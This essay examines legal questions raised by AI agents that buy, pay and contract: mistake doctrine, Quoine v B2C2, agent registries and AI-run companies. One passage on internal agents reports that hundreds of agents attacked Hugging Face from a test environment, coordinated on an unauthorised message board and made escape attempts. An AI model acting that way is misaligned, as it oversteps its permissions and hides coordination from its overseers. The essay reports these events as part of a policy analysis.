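The other defence depends on who runs the agent. A customer who uses a shopping assistant on a provider's website is arguably dealing with the provider's electronic agent, not her own. If she types forty by mistake and the assistant never asks her to confirm, her case looks much closer to paragraph 2. But she must notify "the other person" who received the record and return the goods to that person. This makes sense if the provider is also the seller. If the chairs come from an independent shop, the shop would lose a sale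 because somebody else's software lacked a confirmation screen. Even this reading covers only her own mistake, not an agent that turns a correct instruction for four chairs into an order for forty.

So the narrow reading is the stronger one, at least for sales by independent shops. Maryland's statute on software and other digital information has more generous wording. As reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, it covers an error in a message "created by a consumer using an information processing system" when nobody provided a reasonable way to detect and correct or avoid the error. Under that wording, a court could more easily treat an AI agent as a system the consumer was using, but the statute would not help with a purchase of physical goods such as chairs.

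Under the narrow reading, the customer must rely on the general law of mistake. In most American states, a party who alone was mistaken must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, materially affected the bargain, and was not a risk that party bore. To escape the contract, the party must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

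The customer may have a reasonable case if the order sends forty dining chairs to a one-bedroom flat, because the shop had reason to suspect a mistake. The Ohio workshop has a weak case over its $740 dust extractor because the price was ordinary and the dealer could not see the manager's $500 limit. In both cases, the seller would argue that people who let software shop without a firm cap have accepted the risk that it buys the wrong thing. Courts have not yet settled how much weight that argument deserves.

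### Quoine v. B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on undoing a deal between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary update to the program that placed those offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped producing new offers, and the existing ones dwindled over the next six days.

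On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, paying in bitcoin. The sellers included B2C2, a trading firm whose own software had run out of market prices. That software was using a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had programmed. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

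The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in the accounts. This was technically simple, but Quoine had told customers in its terms that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found no term, express or implied, that entitled it to cancel these trades.

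Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party actually knew that the other was mistaken about a term. A court can also set a contract aside if a party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. These rules were hard to apply because no human on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them.

Both programs were deterministic, so the majority could trace their behaviour to choices a person had made. The judges therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, and meaning to profit from the mistake. They considered Boonen's knowledge up to the moment of the trades, because a programmer might discover a problem after setting the price and leave the software running to exploit it.

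They accepted that Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the two customers' mistake was about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. The contracts were valid, and Quoine had broken its own agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what the computers had done. The answer was clear from Boonen's email the next morning, which had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought the court should allow the reversal, since nobody had suggested it would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

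B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine acted, so a clean reversal was already becoming difficult. The dissent is still attractive on these facts, because an obvious fault had produced an enormous windfall. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand, but it also lets some very unfair trades stand.

The majority's method is hard to apply to an AI agent. The engineers who trained the underlying model made no decision about the price of ether, and the agent may respond differently to the same market on two occasions. A court might instead ask whether the deployer saw the agent taking advantage of other people's errors and left it running. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

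### Getting the money back

Reversing a payment is different from undoing a purchase. If a bank returns the buyer's money, the contract may still stand, in which case the seller can sue for the price. A court may also order a refund of a payment that no bank would have reversed. For the Ohio workshop's $740 dust extractor, much depends on the method of payment.

If the AI agent paid by card, the workshop can ask its bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Card networks allow chargebacks on listed grounds, such as undelivered goods or unauthorised payments, often within about 120 days. Neither of these grounds fits, because the dealer delivered what the agent ordered and the agent used a card the workshop had given it. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling chargebacks, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 add duties for agent platforms but contain no separate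 dispute rules for purchases by agents. The workshop would have to file its complaint under categories written for human shoppers.

A wire transfer between businesses is harder to reverse. In the United States it falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. After the dealer's bank has accepted the payment, the workshop can cancel it only if that bank agrees, and only if the payment was unauthorised or involved certain mistakes, such as paying twice, paying the wrong recipient or paying more than the recipient was owed. If an agent sent $7,400 for a $740 machine, that would be such a mistake, but if it agreed to pay $740 and then paid it, that would not, even though the manager had set a limit of $500.

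The agent might also pay in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it, so the dealer would have to send a new payment to refund the money. Some large issuers can freeze tokens held at a particular address, and the GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin statute of 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so when lawfully ordered. Freezing can help after a theft, but a manager who only objects to the price of a dust extractor is unlikely to obtain such an order.

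The dealer sells the same machine on the same terms in all three cases. A test based on payment would make the agent's status depend on which method it happened to use.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, for example an email to a customer. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. This rough estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 calls that Anthropic's models made for customers of its public API. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify each call from its context.

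That share comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample, but it doesn't measure how many agents took irreversible actions. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. If an agent made 499 edits and then emailed a customer in every job, only 0.2% of its actions would be irreversible.

The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic often could not tell real actions from tests. For example, it could not confirm that the financial trades its model ordered took place. The figure also does not measure dealings with outsiders, because an order for a returnable drill might not count as irreversible, although an email to a customer does.

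### A boundary or a measure of strictness

The best reason to draw the line at irreversible actions is that the rule would cover few actions. If the irreversible share is anywhere near 0.8%, a duty to keep records would not apply to most of what agents do. It would mainly protect the people who stand to lose most, since someone who can get a full refund has less need of a regulator.

However, reversible dealings also need an accountable person. The shop can refund the drill only if it knows whose money to return, and the customer can send back forty chairs only if she can find the seller. If an agent trades anonymously, a purchase that is reversible in principle may be impossible to undo. A rule that exempted reversible dealings could therefore remove the records needed to reverse them.

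Reversibility works much better for deciding how strict the duties should be once an agent deals with outsiders. The furniture maker could let its agent buy drills from shops that accept returns, but require a human buyer's approval before the agent sends a wire transfer or orders oak cut to size. Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation before riskier payments, such as those to unusual merchants, for atypical amounts or by a new method. This approach also rewards sellers and providers for making actions easier to undo, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay.

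Anthropic argues against requiring a human to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The company sells AI agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the example of the buyer who approves two hundred orders in a morning without opening them supports its argument. Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo would give that buyer fewer orders to check and more reason to read them.

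Any scale of reversibility has to include the counterparty's costs. The furniture maker can cancel an order for specially cut planks with one email, but the timber yard may be left with planks that nobody else wants. Under a rule based only on the deployer's costs, this order would count as easily reversible.

The strictness of the duties should depend on how much an agent can do before a person is likely to check, as well as on whether each action can be undone. A 48-hour delay is no help if an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday. An agent could also place hundreds of returnable orders over the same weekend. Revoking its registration on Monday would prevent further orders, but the staff might need weeks to return the ones already placed.

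## Where agent registries would draw the line

The designer of an agent registry must decide which agents belong in it before those agents have done anything, so every registry proposal implies a line between tools and economic actors. None of the proposals discussed here yet requires anyone to register.

### Finding someone to sue

A claimant can sue a company without finding out who owns it, because the company's registration gives a name, an address and someone designated to receive legal papers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that markets will need something similar for AI agents.

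A timber yard that has sent planks to an address supplied by an AI agent may know that the agent's deployer owes it money but not who the deployer is. Early agents such as OpenAI's Operator avoided this problem because the user had to enter a name and card details for each purchase. AI companies want later agents to work for days without the user's help.

Hadfield's registration requirement is broad, covering AI systems that operate with a high degree of autonomy in markets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a more precise rule, under which any agent "entering into a contract or transaction" would need a registration naming a human or organisation accountable for all its actions. The public record would show whom to sue and where to serve legal papers. Hadfield leaves open whether the record should name the user or the developer of the underlying model, because that depends on which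 of them the legislature makes liable.

The businesses an agent deals with would check its registration. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may work in the country, and so do banks that open accounts for unregistered companies. Hadfield uses these examples for a registry of AI models and extends the idea to agents. The timber yard would have to look up an agent before accepting its order. The government could revoke an agent's registration if it broke the law or did not meet training requirements, and law-abiding sellers would then turn it away. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch", although the software would keep running.

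Revoking an agent's registration stops its purchases only once sellers check the registry. If the yard checks the registration only when the agent opens an account, and the government revokes it a week later, the agent can go on ordering oak. Checking the registration at every order would solve this. An online shop could automate the check, but it would be a nuisance for a yard that takes orders by email. A mistaken revocation could also stop the furniture maker's purchasing overnight, so the company would need a quick way to appeal. The statute should make clear that the agent's existing contracts still stand, or the yard might lose payment for planks it has already cut.

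*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a fuller record that would link the agent to a responsible person and to the documents that define its authority. The yard could then see the purchasing system's £5,000 limit before accepting its order for £50,000. This would also help the furniture maker, since a yard that could easily have read the limit would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the system could spend more. But if the documents were public, every supplier could see how much the furniture maker was prepared to pay.

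### Pseudonyms with a legal person behind them

In August 2026 Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design, which lets a deployer stay anonymous to most of the people its agent deals with.

The agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a legal person and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it. In existing identity standards, "pairwise" means that each recipient sees a different identifier, so two timber yards could not compare records and discover they had the same customer.

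The registry also holds a profile of the agent. This would normally list the agent's AI models, the tests they have been through, the provider, the person the agent acts for, what it may do and who approved that. Counterparties choose how much to check. A shop selling £60 of sandpaper might ignore the agent's identity. A yard selling £8,000 of oak might confirm that the identifier exists, and for a £50,000 order it might ask about the agent's authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process after the agent caused harm.

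An agent needs a registered identifier when a counterparty asks for one, or when the rules for a risky activity, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips, require one. An agent without an identifier may be refused, but it faces no other penalty.

Industry could start on this design without a new statute, but revocation has little effect on an agent whose counterparties skip the check. Another objection, from Hadfield's paper, is that private registries can manage relations among their members and the parties to a transaction, but not with third parties. The workshop's design partly meets this objection by letting outsiders ask the registry to trace an identifier, but they could not trace an agent that never had one. The two plans could be adopted in sequence. Sellers would first get used to voluntary checks, and a legislature could later make them compulsory for the transactions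 where skipping them had caused trouble.

### Registration as admission to large platforms

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a different purpose, which is to let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day, and will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

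The bill would require large platforms to open interfaces to AI agents, and a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents used them. The June draft applies to consumer-facing platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The provider would have to register whether its agents buy a sofa or only change someone's account settings.

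The draft largely lets the FTC decide what the record contains, and the FTC may let providers register by stating that they comply (self-attestation). The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. As worded, the draft seems to let an agent start work up to six months before anyone evaluates its provider's registration. The FTC can later deregister a provider that violates its duties, and platforms may block the agents of unregistered providers. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

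These duties protect the user. An agent must follow the user's directions, must not profit at the user's expense, and must keep real-time records that the user can inspect. Senator Mark Warner said in announcing the draft that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A shop that sells to the agent is not one of those people, and the draft gives it no right to see the records, which the user can have deleted.

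The bill also does not settle when an agent binds its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point out, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. A large platform could admit a registered agent, sell it a $740 dust extractor, and still end up in the same dispute with the Ohio workshop over the manager's $500 limit. The June draft would create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", so the question might be answered later.

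Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. Perplexity's Comet assistant, the agent in the best-known dispute over platform access, works in much this way and so might not have to register.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. This matters because the FTC would do more than keep a list of addresses; under the bill, it could shut a provider out of every large platform's agent interface. Goodman also argues that nobody can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why, which the FTC would need to deregister a provider fairly.

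### Identity without an owner's name

Two technical schemes give agents an identity without necessarily revealing who is responsible for them. The first appears in *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may post such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this individual submission. It expires on 30 April 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

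Drake wants to stop people from creating identities in bulk. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own security chip or hardware token, with proof from the manufacturer that it is genuine, so a fraudster would need a thousand devices to create a thousand identities. At the lowest level, a software key is enough, and the credentials show that the identity has no hardware behind it. Competing registrars check the evidence, and counterparties decide how much to trust the result.

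Enrolment is voluntary, does not depend on what the agent does, and does not require a human operator. The record contains a permanent identifier, the agent's status and its hardware history. It must not contain an operator's contact details, though a registrar may hold those separately. Drake deliberately gives nobody the power to revoke an identity. A counterparty can refuse to deal with an agent, and the governing body can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but withdrawal affects every agent the registrar serves until that agent moves to another registrar.

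Under this scheme, the timber yard could learn that it was dealing with the same agent that paid promptly last year, but might not learn whom to sue if the agent stopped paying. Drake's company runs the working version, which is in beta, and Drake also operates the two services that the draft lists as accepting its identities.

The second scheme, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. It is formally a draft, but developers have already deployed a version. It is meant for agents that deal with other organisations' agents without existing trust. Every participant must register, and its entry links to a file describing its services. The system also stores customers' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. The specification leaves users to verify that the web domain in an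 agent's entry belongs to that agent. An agent that behaves badly risks poor ratings, but nobody can delete its entry.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted about 173,000 agents registered on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between the launch in late January 2026 and 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and a live address where the agent offered a service, or roughly 12,000 working agents in total. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a description, and the researchers could retrieve and read the description for only 72.

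The ratings were also unreliable. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fake accounts working together. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the others. The system for independent checks was not yet running. Owners can also transfer registrations, so a buyer could apparently acquire a good record that another operator had earned.

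These figures show the risk of cheap registration that nobody checks, but they do not show that a registry would fail if sellers had to verify entries and a named person was accountable for each one.

### The triggers compared

The proposals fit the four tests as follows:

| Proposal | What triggers registration | Closest test | An agent that would escape | A harmless agent it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
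| Hadfield | Acting with high autonomy in markets | Reach, limited to trade | One that drafts orders for a buyer who approves them unread | One that reorders printer paper |
| *An Economy of AI Agents* | Entering into a contract or transaction | Commitment | One that sends a timber yard a misleading forecast | One that clicks "I agree" to see a price list |
| Hadfield and colleagues | A counterparty's request, or a rule for a risky activity | None, though checks increase with the stakes | One whose counterparties never ask | Hardly any, as most checks are optional |
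| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Using a large platform's interface for agents | Reach, limited to large platforms | One that orders £50,000 of oak from a timber yard | One that changes account settings |
| Drake | The operator's or agent's choice | None | Any that does not enrol | None, as enrolment is voluntary |
| De Rossi and colleagues | Joining the protocol | Reach, limited to participants | Any outside the protocol | A placeholder that offers no service |

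The contract trigger is the best of these for a compulsory registry. It covers the timber order wherever the agent places it, while the AI AGENT Act would cover it only on a very large platform. A company can also apply the trigger in advance, if the rule exempts ordinary website terms and treats orders that a buyer approves without reading as the agent's own.

No proposal uses irreversibility as its trigger for registration. The workshop's design comes closest, since it suggests stricter checks for large transfers of money and for work with biological materials. The contract trigger would still determine whether an agent has to register, but how much the agent has to show would depend on whether its actions can be reversed.

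### Why reliance makes a poor trigger

Under the contract trigger, Air Canada would not have had to register its chatbot, because the chatbot gave information to Moffatt, who bought the tickets separately. Registration must come before an agent starts work, when nobody has relied on it yet, so a legislator would struggle to close this gap by requiring registration for any agent that outsiders rely on.

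The rule would therefore have to name jobs that usually lead people to act, such as quoting prices, explaining refunds or forecasting orders. Companies could apply such a list, but it would cover nearly every customer service chatbot.

Requiring customer-service chatbots to register would also be hard to enforce. Hadfield's system depends on the counterparty having a natural moment to check the register, such as when a yard accepts an order. A customer reading an answer about bereavement fares has no such moment, and few people would consult a register before believing an airline's website. Checking would not have helped Moffatt anyway, because the chatbot was obviously Air Canada's. When it is clear who deployed a chatbot, liability for wrong answers does more good than registration.

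Some cases remain unresolved, such as when the furniture maker's system sends its forecast from an anonymous email address and the yard does not know whom to blame for an error. A duty to disclose the deployer would address this without anyone having to predict who will rely on which outputs.

### Copies and agents that vanish

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work with a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which program chose to use the contractor's connection.

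It makes more sense to register the deployment than each copy, because a registry of copies would fill up with programs that had run for a few seconds. The furniture maker's purchasing system would have one entry however many copies were running, and the company would number the copies in its own log. The timber yard wants to be paid and does not care which copy ordered the planks. The company should keep the log at least until the yard's time to sue has run out, however briefly the copy ran.

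Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI system's action and a human "thin" identity. That link is enough for an unpaid invoice, but they argue that the law also needs "thick" identity, which would separate AI agents with different goals so that a penalty reaches the one that misbehaved. They propose a new kind of legal entity to provide it.

If all copies of an agent share a single registry entry, revoking it because one copy misbehaves shuts out all of them. That is the right result if the copies share a fault. If someone has tampered with only one copy, the registry should be able to cancel that copy's credentials alone. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can track how agents descend from one another and what each is allowed to do, whether they exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

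Hardware can help make an agent's identity harder to steal. Drake's scheme locks the agent's key inside its machine's security chip, so a copy on another machine cannot use it. But malicious software on the original machine may still be able to use the key, and so may any number of copies the deployer runs there.

Agents also pass work to agents that other companies run. Warner's June draft would allow this only with the user's express and specific permission, which the user could withdraw. The second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first. A registry for commercial dealings could adopt this rule and add that the first deployer stays responsible to the counterparty unless the counterparty agrees to deal with someone else.

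### Privacy and small deployers

A public register suits companies, whose names and addresses are generally public already. It suits someone whose agent buys medicine much less, because a pharmacy's supplier or an advertiser might connect the purchase to their name. Pseudonyms remove most of that risk. But if a timber yard needs a court order to find out who owes it £900, the search could cost more than the debt. The registry could instead release the name when the yard produces an unpaid invoice and proof of delivery, and penalise false requests.

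Identity checks also affect people who don't use an agent. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that websites may ask these people to prove they are human.

Registration would burden small deployers most. Warner's draft treats a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so a hobbyist whose home-made agent buys concert tickets on a large platform would have the same basic duties as a big AI company. Self-attestation would limit the paperwork, but the hobbyist would still have to protect data, keep records and act with reasonable care.

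Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, now advises a foundation that hopes to run a voluntary ".agent" domain for public-facing agents. Dyson wants anyone who registers such a name to carry liability insurance, and trusts an insurer with money at stake more than a marketing firm. The added expense is deliberate, and Dyson calls it "good friction". It would probably be reasonable for an airline, but a two-person joinery might give up its agent or avoid the domain. The scheme is mainly for agents sold to individuals and small businesses, because Dyson expects larger customers to rely on direct contracts.

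Providers could take on much of the work of registering. If the company that sells the purchasing system registers once for all its customers, the furniture maker has nothing to file. But the timber yard would then find the provider's name in the register when it needs the furniture maker's. Provider registration works only if the provider also keeps a list of its deployers and discloses the right name on a proper request. A legislature could also exempt agents with a firm spending cap of perhaps a few hundred pounds a month, which would leave out most hobbyists.

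### Agents that never register

Fraudsters have no reason to register honestly, and Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. The duty Hadfield would place on counterparties is a good answer when sellers know they are dealing with software. But a timber yard that receives an email from "Sam in purchasing" may have no way to tell whether Sam is a person. If the duty applies only to agents the yard can recognise, agents that pretend to be people gain an advantage.

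The yard can protect itself by checking any unfamiliar customer, human or not, who wants £50,000 of oak on credit. Suppliers had good reason to do this before AI agents existed.

Strict rules could also shut agents out of ordinary payment systems, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that those agents may turn to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. This is a reason to keep registration cheap for honest deployers, but it does not justify dropping the checks, since most companies that buy timber want to keep their bank accounts and suppliers.

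### Whether existing duties are enough

A sceptic could reasonably doubt that agent registries are needed, since the deployer is already responsible. UETA and UNCITRAL's Model Law attribute an agent's order to the person who used the agent, and a company that deploys an agent already appears in a company register. If the furniture maker's agent writes from the company's email address and pays with the company's card, listing it in a second register adds almost nothing.

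The sceptic is probably right about most everyday purchases. But attribution does not help the yard until it knows whose agent placed the order. This becomes a problem when an agent deals with strangers and does not name its deployer, or gives a name they cannot check. A duty to disclose the deployer at the start of a dealing would be the simplest remedy for a missing name. A registry would help with a false one, because the yard could compare what the agent told it with an independent record. Checking the registry is worth some trouble for a large order on credit, but not for a packet of sandpaper that the buyer has already paid for.

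### Purely internal agents

Hadfield asks whether model registration should extend to a business that downloads an AI model and uses it only for its own processes, and answers that it depends on the risks the model poses. Model registration is meant to show the government what developers are building. Developers would confidentially report how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. A dangerous model may warrant that attention even if it is never used with customers.

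The answer for agents should be different because the registry has a different purpose. Hadfield wants agents to register so that the people they deal with can hold someone accountable. An agent that sorts the furniture maker's invoices has no counterparties, so an entry for it would protect nobody and make the registry harder to search. The company should still keep its own list of agents. Davis Wright Tremaine advise in-house lawyers to record every AI agent in the organisation, along with its credentials and network access.

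The strongest argument for including internal agents in a registry is the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's test environment. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the research organisation METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. But a commercial registry would not have stopped them, since Hugging Face was not accepting orders from them and so had no reason to check their registration. Security rules and model registration are better suited to preventing such attacks. Hadfield and colleagues also propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards", which could list agents' attempts to escape during internal use.

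Internal agents do not always stay internal, however. The furniture maker could change a single permission, without installing new software, to let its price-reading system place orders. A registry would miss this change if companies had to report agents only when they first installed them. The company should therefore be required to register once it decides to let the system place orders, and should complete the registration before the first order goes out.

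## Systems that would act in their own name

An AI agent that orders oak for a workshop is an economic actor, but the workshop, not the agent, owes payment. A second, higher threshold separates systems that bind somebody else from systems that would own property, owe debts and be sued themselves. Agent registries fall short of this threshold because they only identify a person who is already accountable. Some proposals from 2026 come closer, mostly by giving legal personality to a company that an AI agent runs.

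### One unpaid invoice, three debtors

Suppose a timber yard delivers $20,000 of oak that an AI agent ordered, and nobody pays the invoice.

If the Ohio workshop deployed the agent, the yard sues the workshop and can collect from anything the workshop owns, such as its bank account, van and machines. If the workshop is a limited liability company, or LLC, the yard normally can't collect from the owner's personal savings. So limited liability can already leave a creditor unpaid without any special law on AI.

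In the second version, the agent manages a company that bought the oak in its own name. The yard sues that company and collects from its assets. Formally, this is much like the first version, but the workshop has an owner who needs timber next month and can answer questions in court, while somebody could have set up the AI-run company last week with $500 and no premises.

In the third version, a legislature has made the AI system a legal person, and the system is the buyer. The yard would need somewhere to deliver legal papers, and the system would need its own money. If the operator switched off the servers, the yard might hold a judgment against a program that no longer ran. A court would also have to decide whether any copy of the program owed the $20,000 too. These problems don't arise today because whoever uses the software is legally responsible for paying.

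| Debtor | Whom the yard sues | What can pay the $20,000 | Main danger for the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ohio workshop | The workshop | Everything the workshop owns | The workshop is insolvent |
| A company run by an AI agent | The company | The company's assets, plus any capital its owner must add | Nobody put in enough money |
| The AI system itself | The system, if a statute allowed it | Whatever the system owned | It owns nothing, or no longer runs |

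An AI agent can run a business without becoming liable for its debts. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. If Luna failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would have a claim against the business that owns the shop, not against Luna.

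### Companies that software might already control

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing American company law already lets software control a legal person. Powell sets out two ways to do it. Both use an LLC managed by its owners, called members, under an operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules.

The simpler method is for a human to form an LLC whose operating agreement says the company will act as the software determines, and then withdraw. Under many state statutes, the company does not have to close when its only member leaves. New York lets the operating agreement set how long the company may go without members, and Bayern points out that the period could be a million years.

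Some states may require every LLC to have a member. In that case, the human forms two LLCs with identical agreements, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, likewise conclude that AI systems can lawfully operate LLCs in several states without continuous human oversight. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the process, Government Technology reports. Her doubt does not undermine Bayern's argument, because in his scenario a human starts the company and then leaves.

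If such a company bought the oak, the yard could sue it like any other LLC, but would have trouble collecting if the company's account was empty. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil", making owners pay when they have abused the company form, but this company has no owner. The yard would have to go after the human who set it up and left. Powell also accepts that the company's position in agency law is unsettled, because a court could see it as a computer program masquerading as a legal person.

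Bayern himself notes that legislatures can easily amend their LLC acts. A rule that dissolves a company soon after its last member leaves would stop the simpler method. Stopping the other method would require a ban on companies owning each other, including in rings of three or more. It might be easier to require that every chain of ownership end with a human or an organisation that humans govern.

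### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 act forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising AI's legal personhood.

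These laws probably don't block Bayern's route. An LLC is already a legal person, so an Idaho court that ordered one to pay for the oak would not be granting personhood to the software running it. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, is aimed at both problems. It would declare that AI systems are not persons and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's officers or managers.

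Delaware has a much narrower law. The act, which is listed by the law firm Morrison Foerster and took effect on 23 April 2026, bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician. It does not address who is liable for a debt, such as money owed to a timber yard.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to overhaul the country's companies law. According to a law firm's summary, Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a company could do business through AI agents without any employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated". The yard would at least see from the name on the order that it was dealing with an automated company. The bill would also stop public registries from adding their own conditions, so a registry apparently could not demand proof of capital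 from automated companies.

PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times as a "non-human corporation" that could have human shareholders but would not need them. But the bill still requires a human who is answerable for the company's debts, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) points out. The yard could then pursue that person for the $20,000, though it normally could not pursue the shareholders of an ordinary company.

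Those provisions may change. When the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill in a Senate committee in June, he met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The debate stalled, and *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that it resumed on 11 August. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that the government decided later that month to amend the bill, chiefly its rules on automated companies. A rival text, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina), also covers automated companies and includes "human responsibility" in its title.

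### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal is more detailed. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which has exactly one member and is managed by an AI agent. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months, and a committee chaired by the Secretary of State would choose the participants.

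The AIC owns the property and owes the debts. Under the draft, the AI agent counts as a "person" only in its role as manager, and no provision lets it own anything. Only the member, not the agent, may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC can sue and be sued at the agent's direction.

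The draft also blocks both of Bayern's methods for this kind of company. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC may not be the member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC may be the member, so the committee would have to check that humans control that LLC.

The capital rules determine what happens to the $20,000 invoice. An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or assets close to cash. If the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC owes only the invoice, it needs more than $70,000 in assets. If it has only $5,000 left, the member must put in a little over $65,000, and the yard can enforce that duty on the company's behalf.

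This gives the yard more recourse than it would usually have against an LLC, whose members generally don't have to top up its funds. But the money goes to the AIC, so other creditors may share it, and Delaware's annual tax of $1,000 is paid first if the company is insolvent. The yard also gains little if the member is itself a shell. The draft calls for proof of the member's own capital at the time of the sandbox application, which may be two years before the invoice is due.

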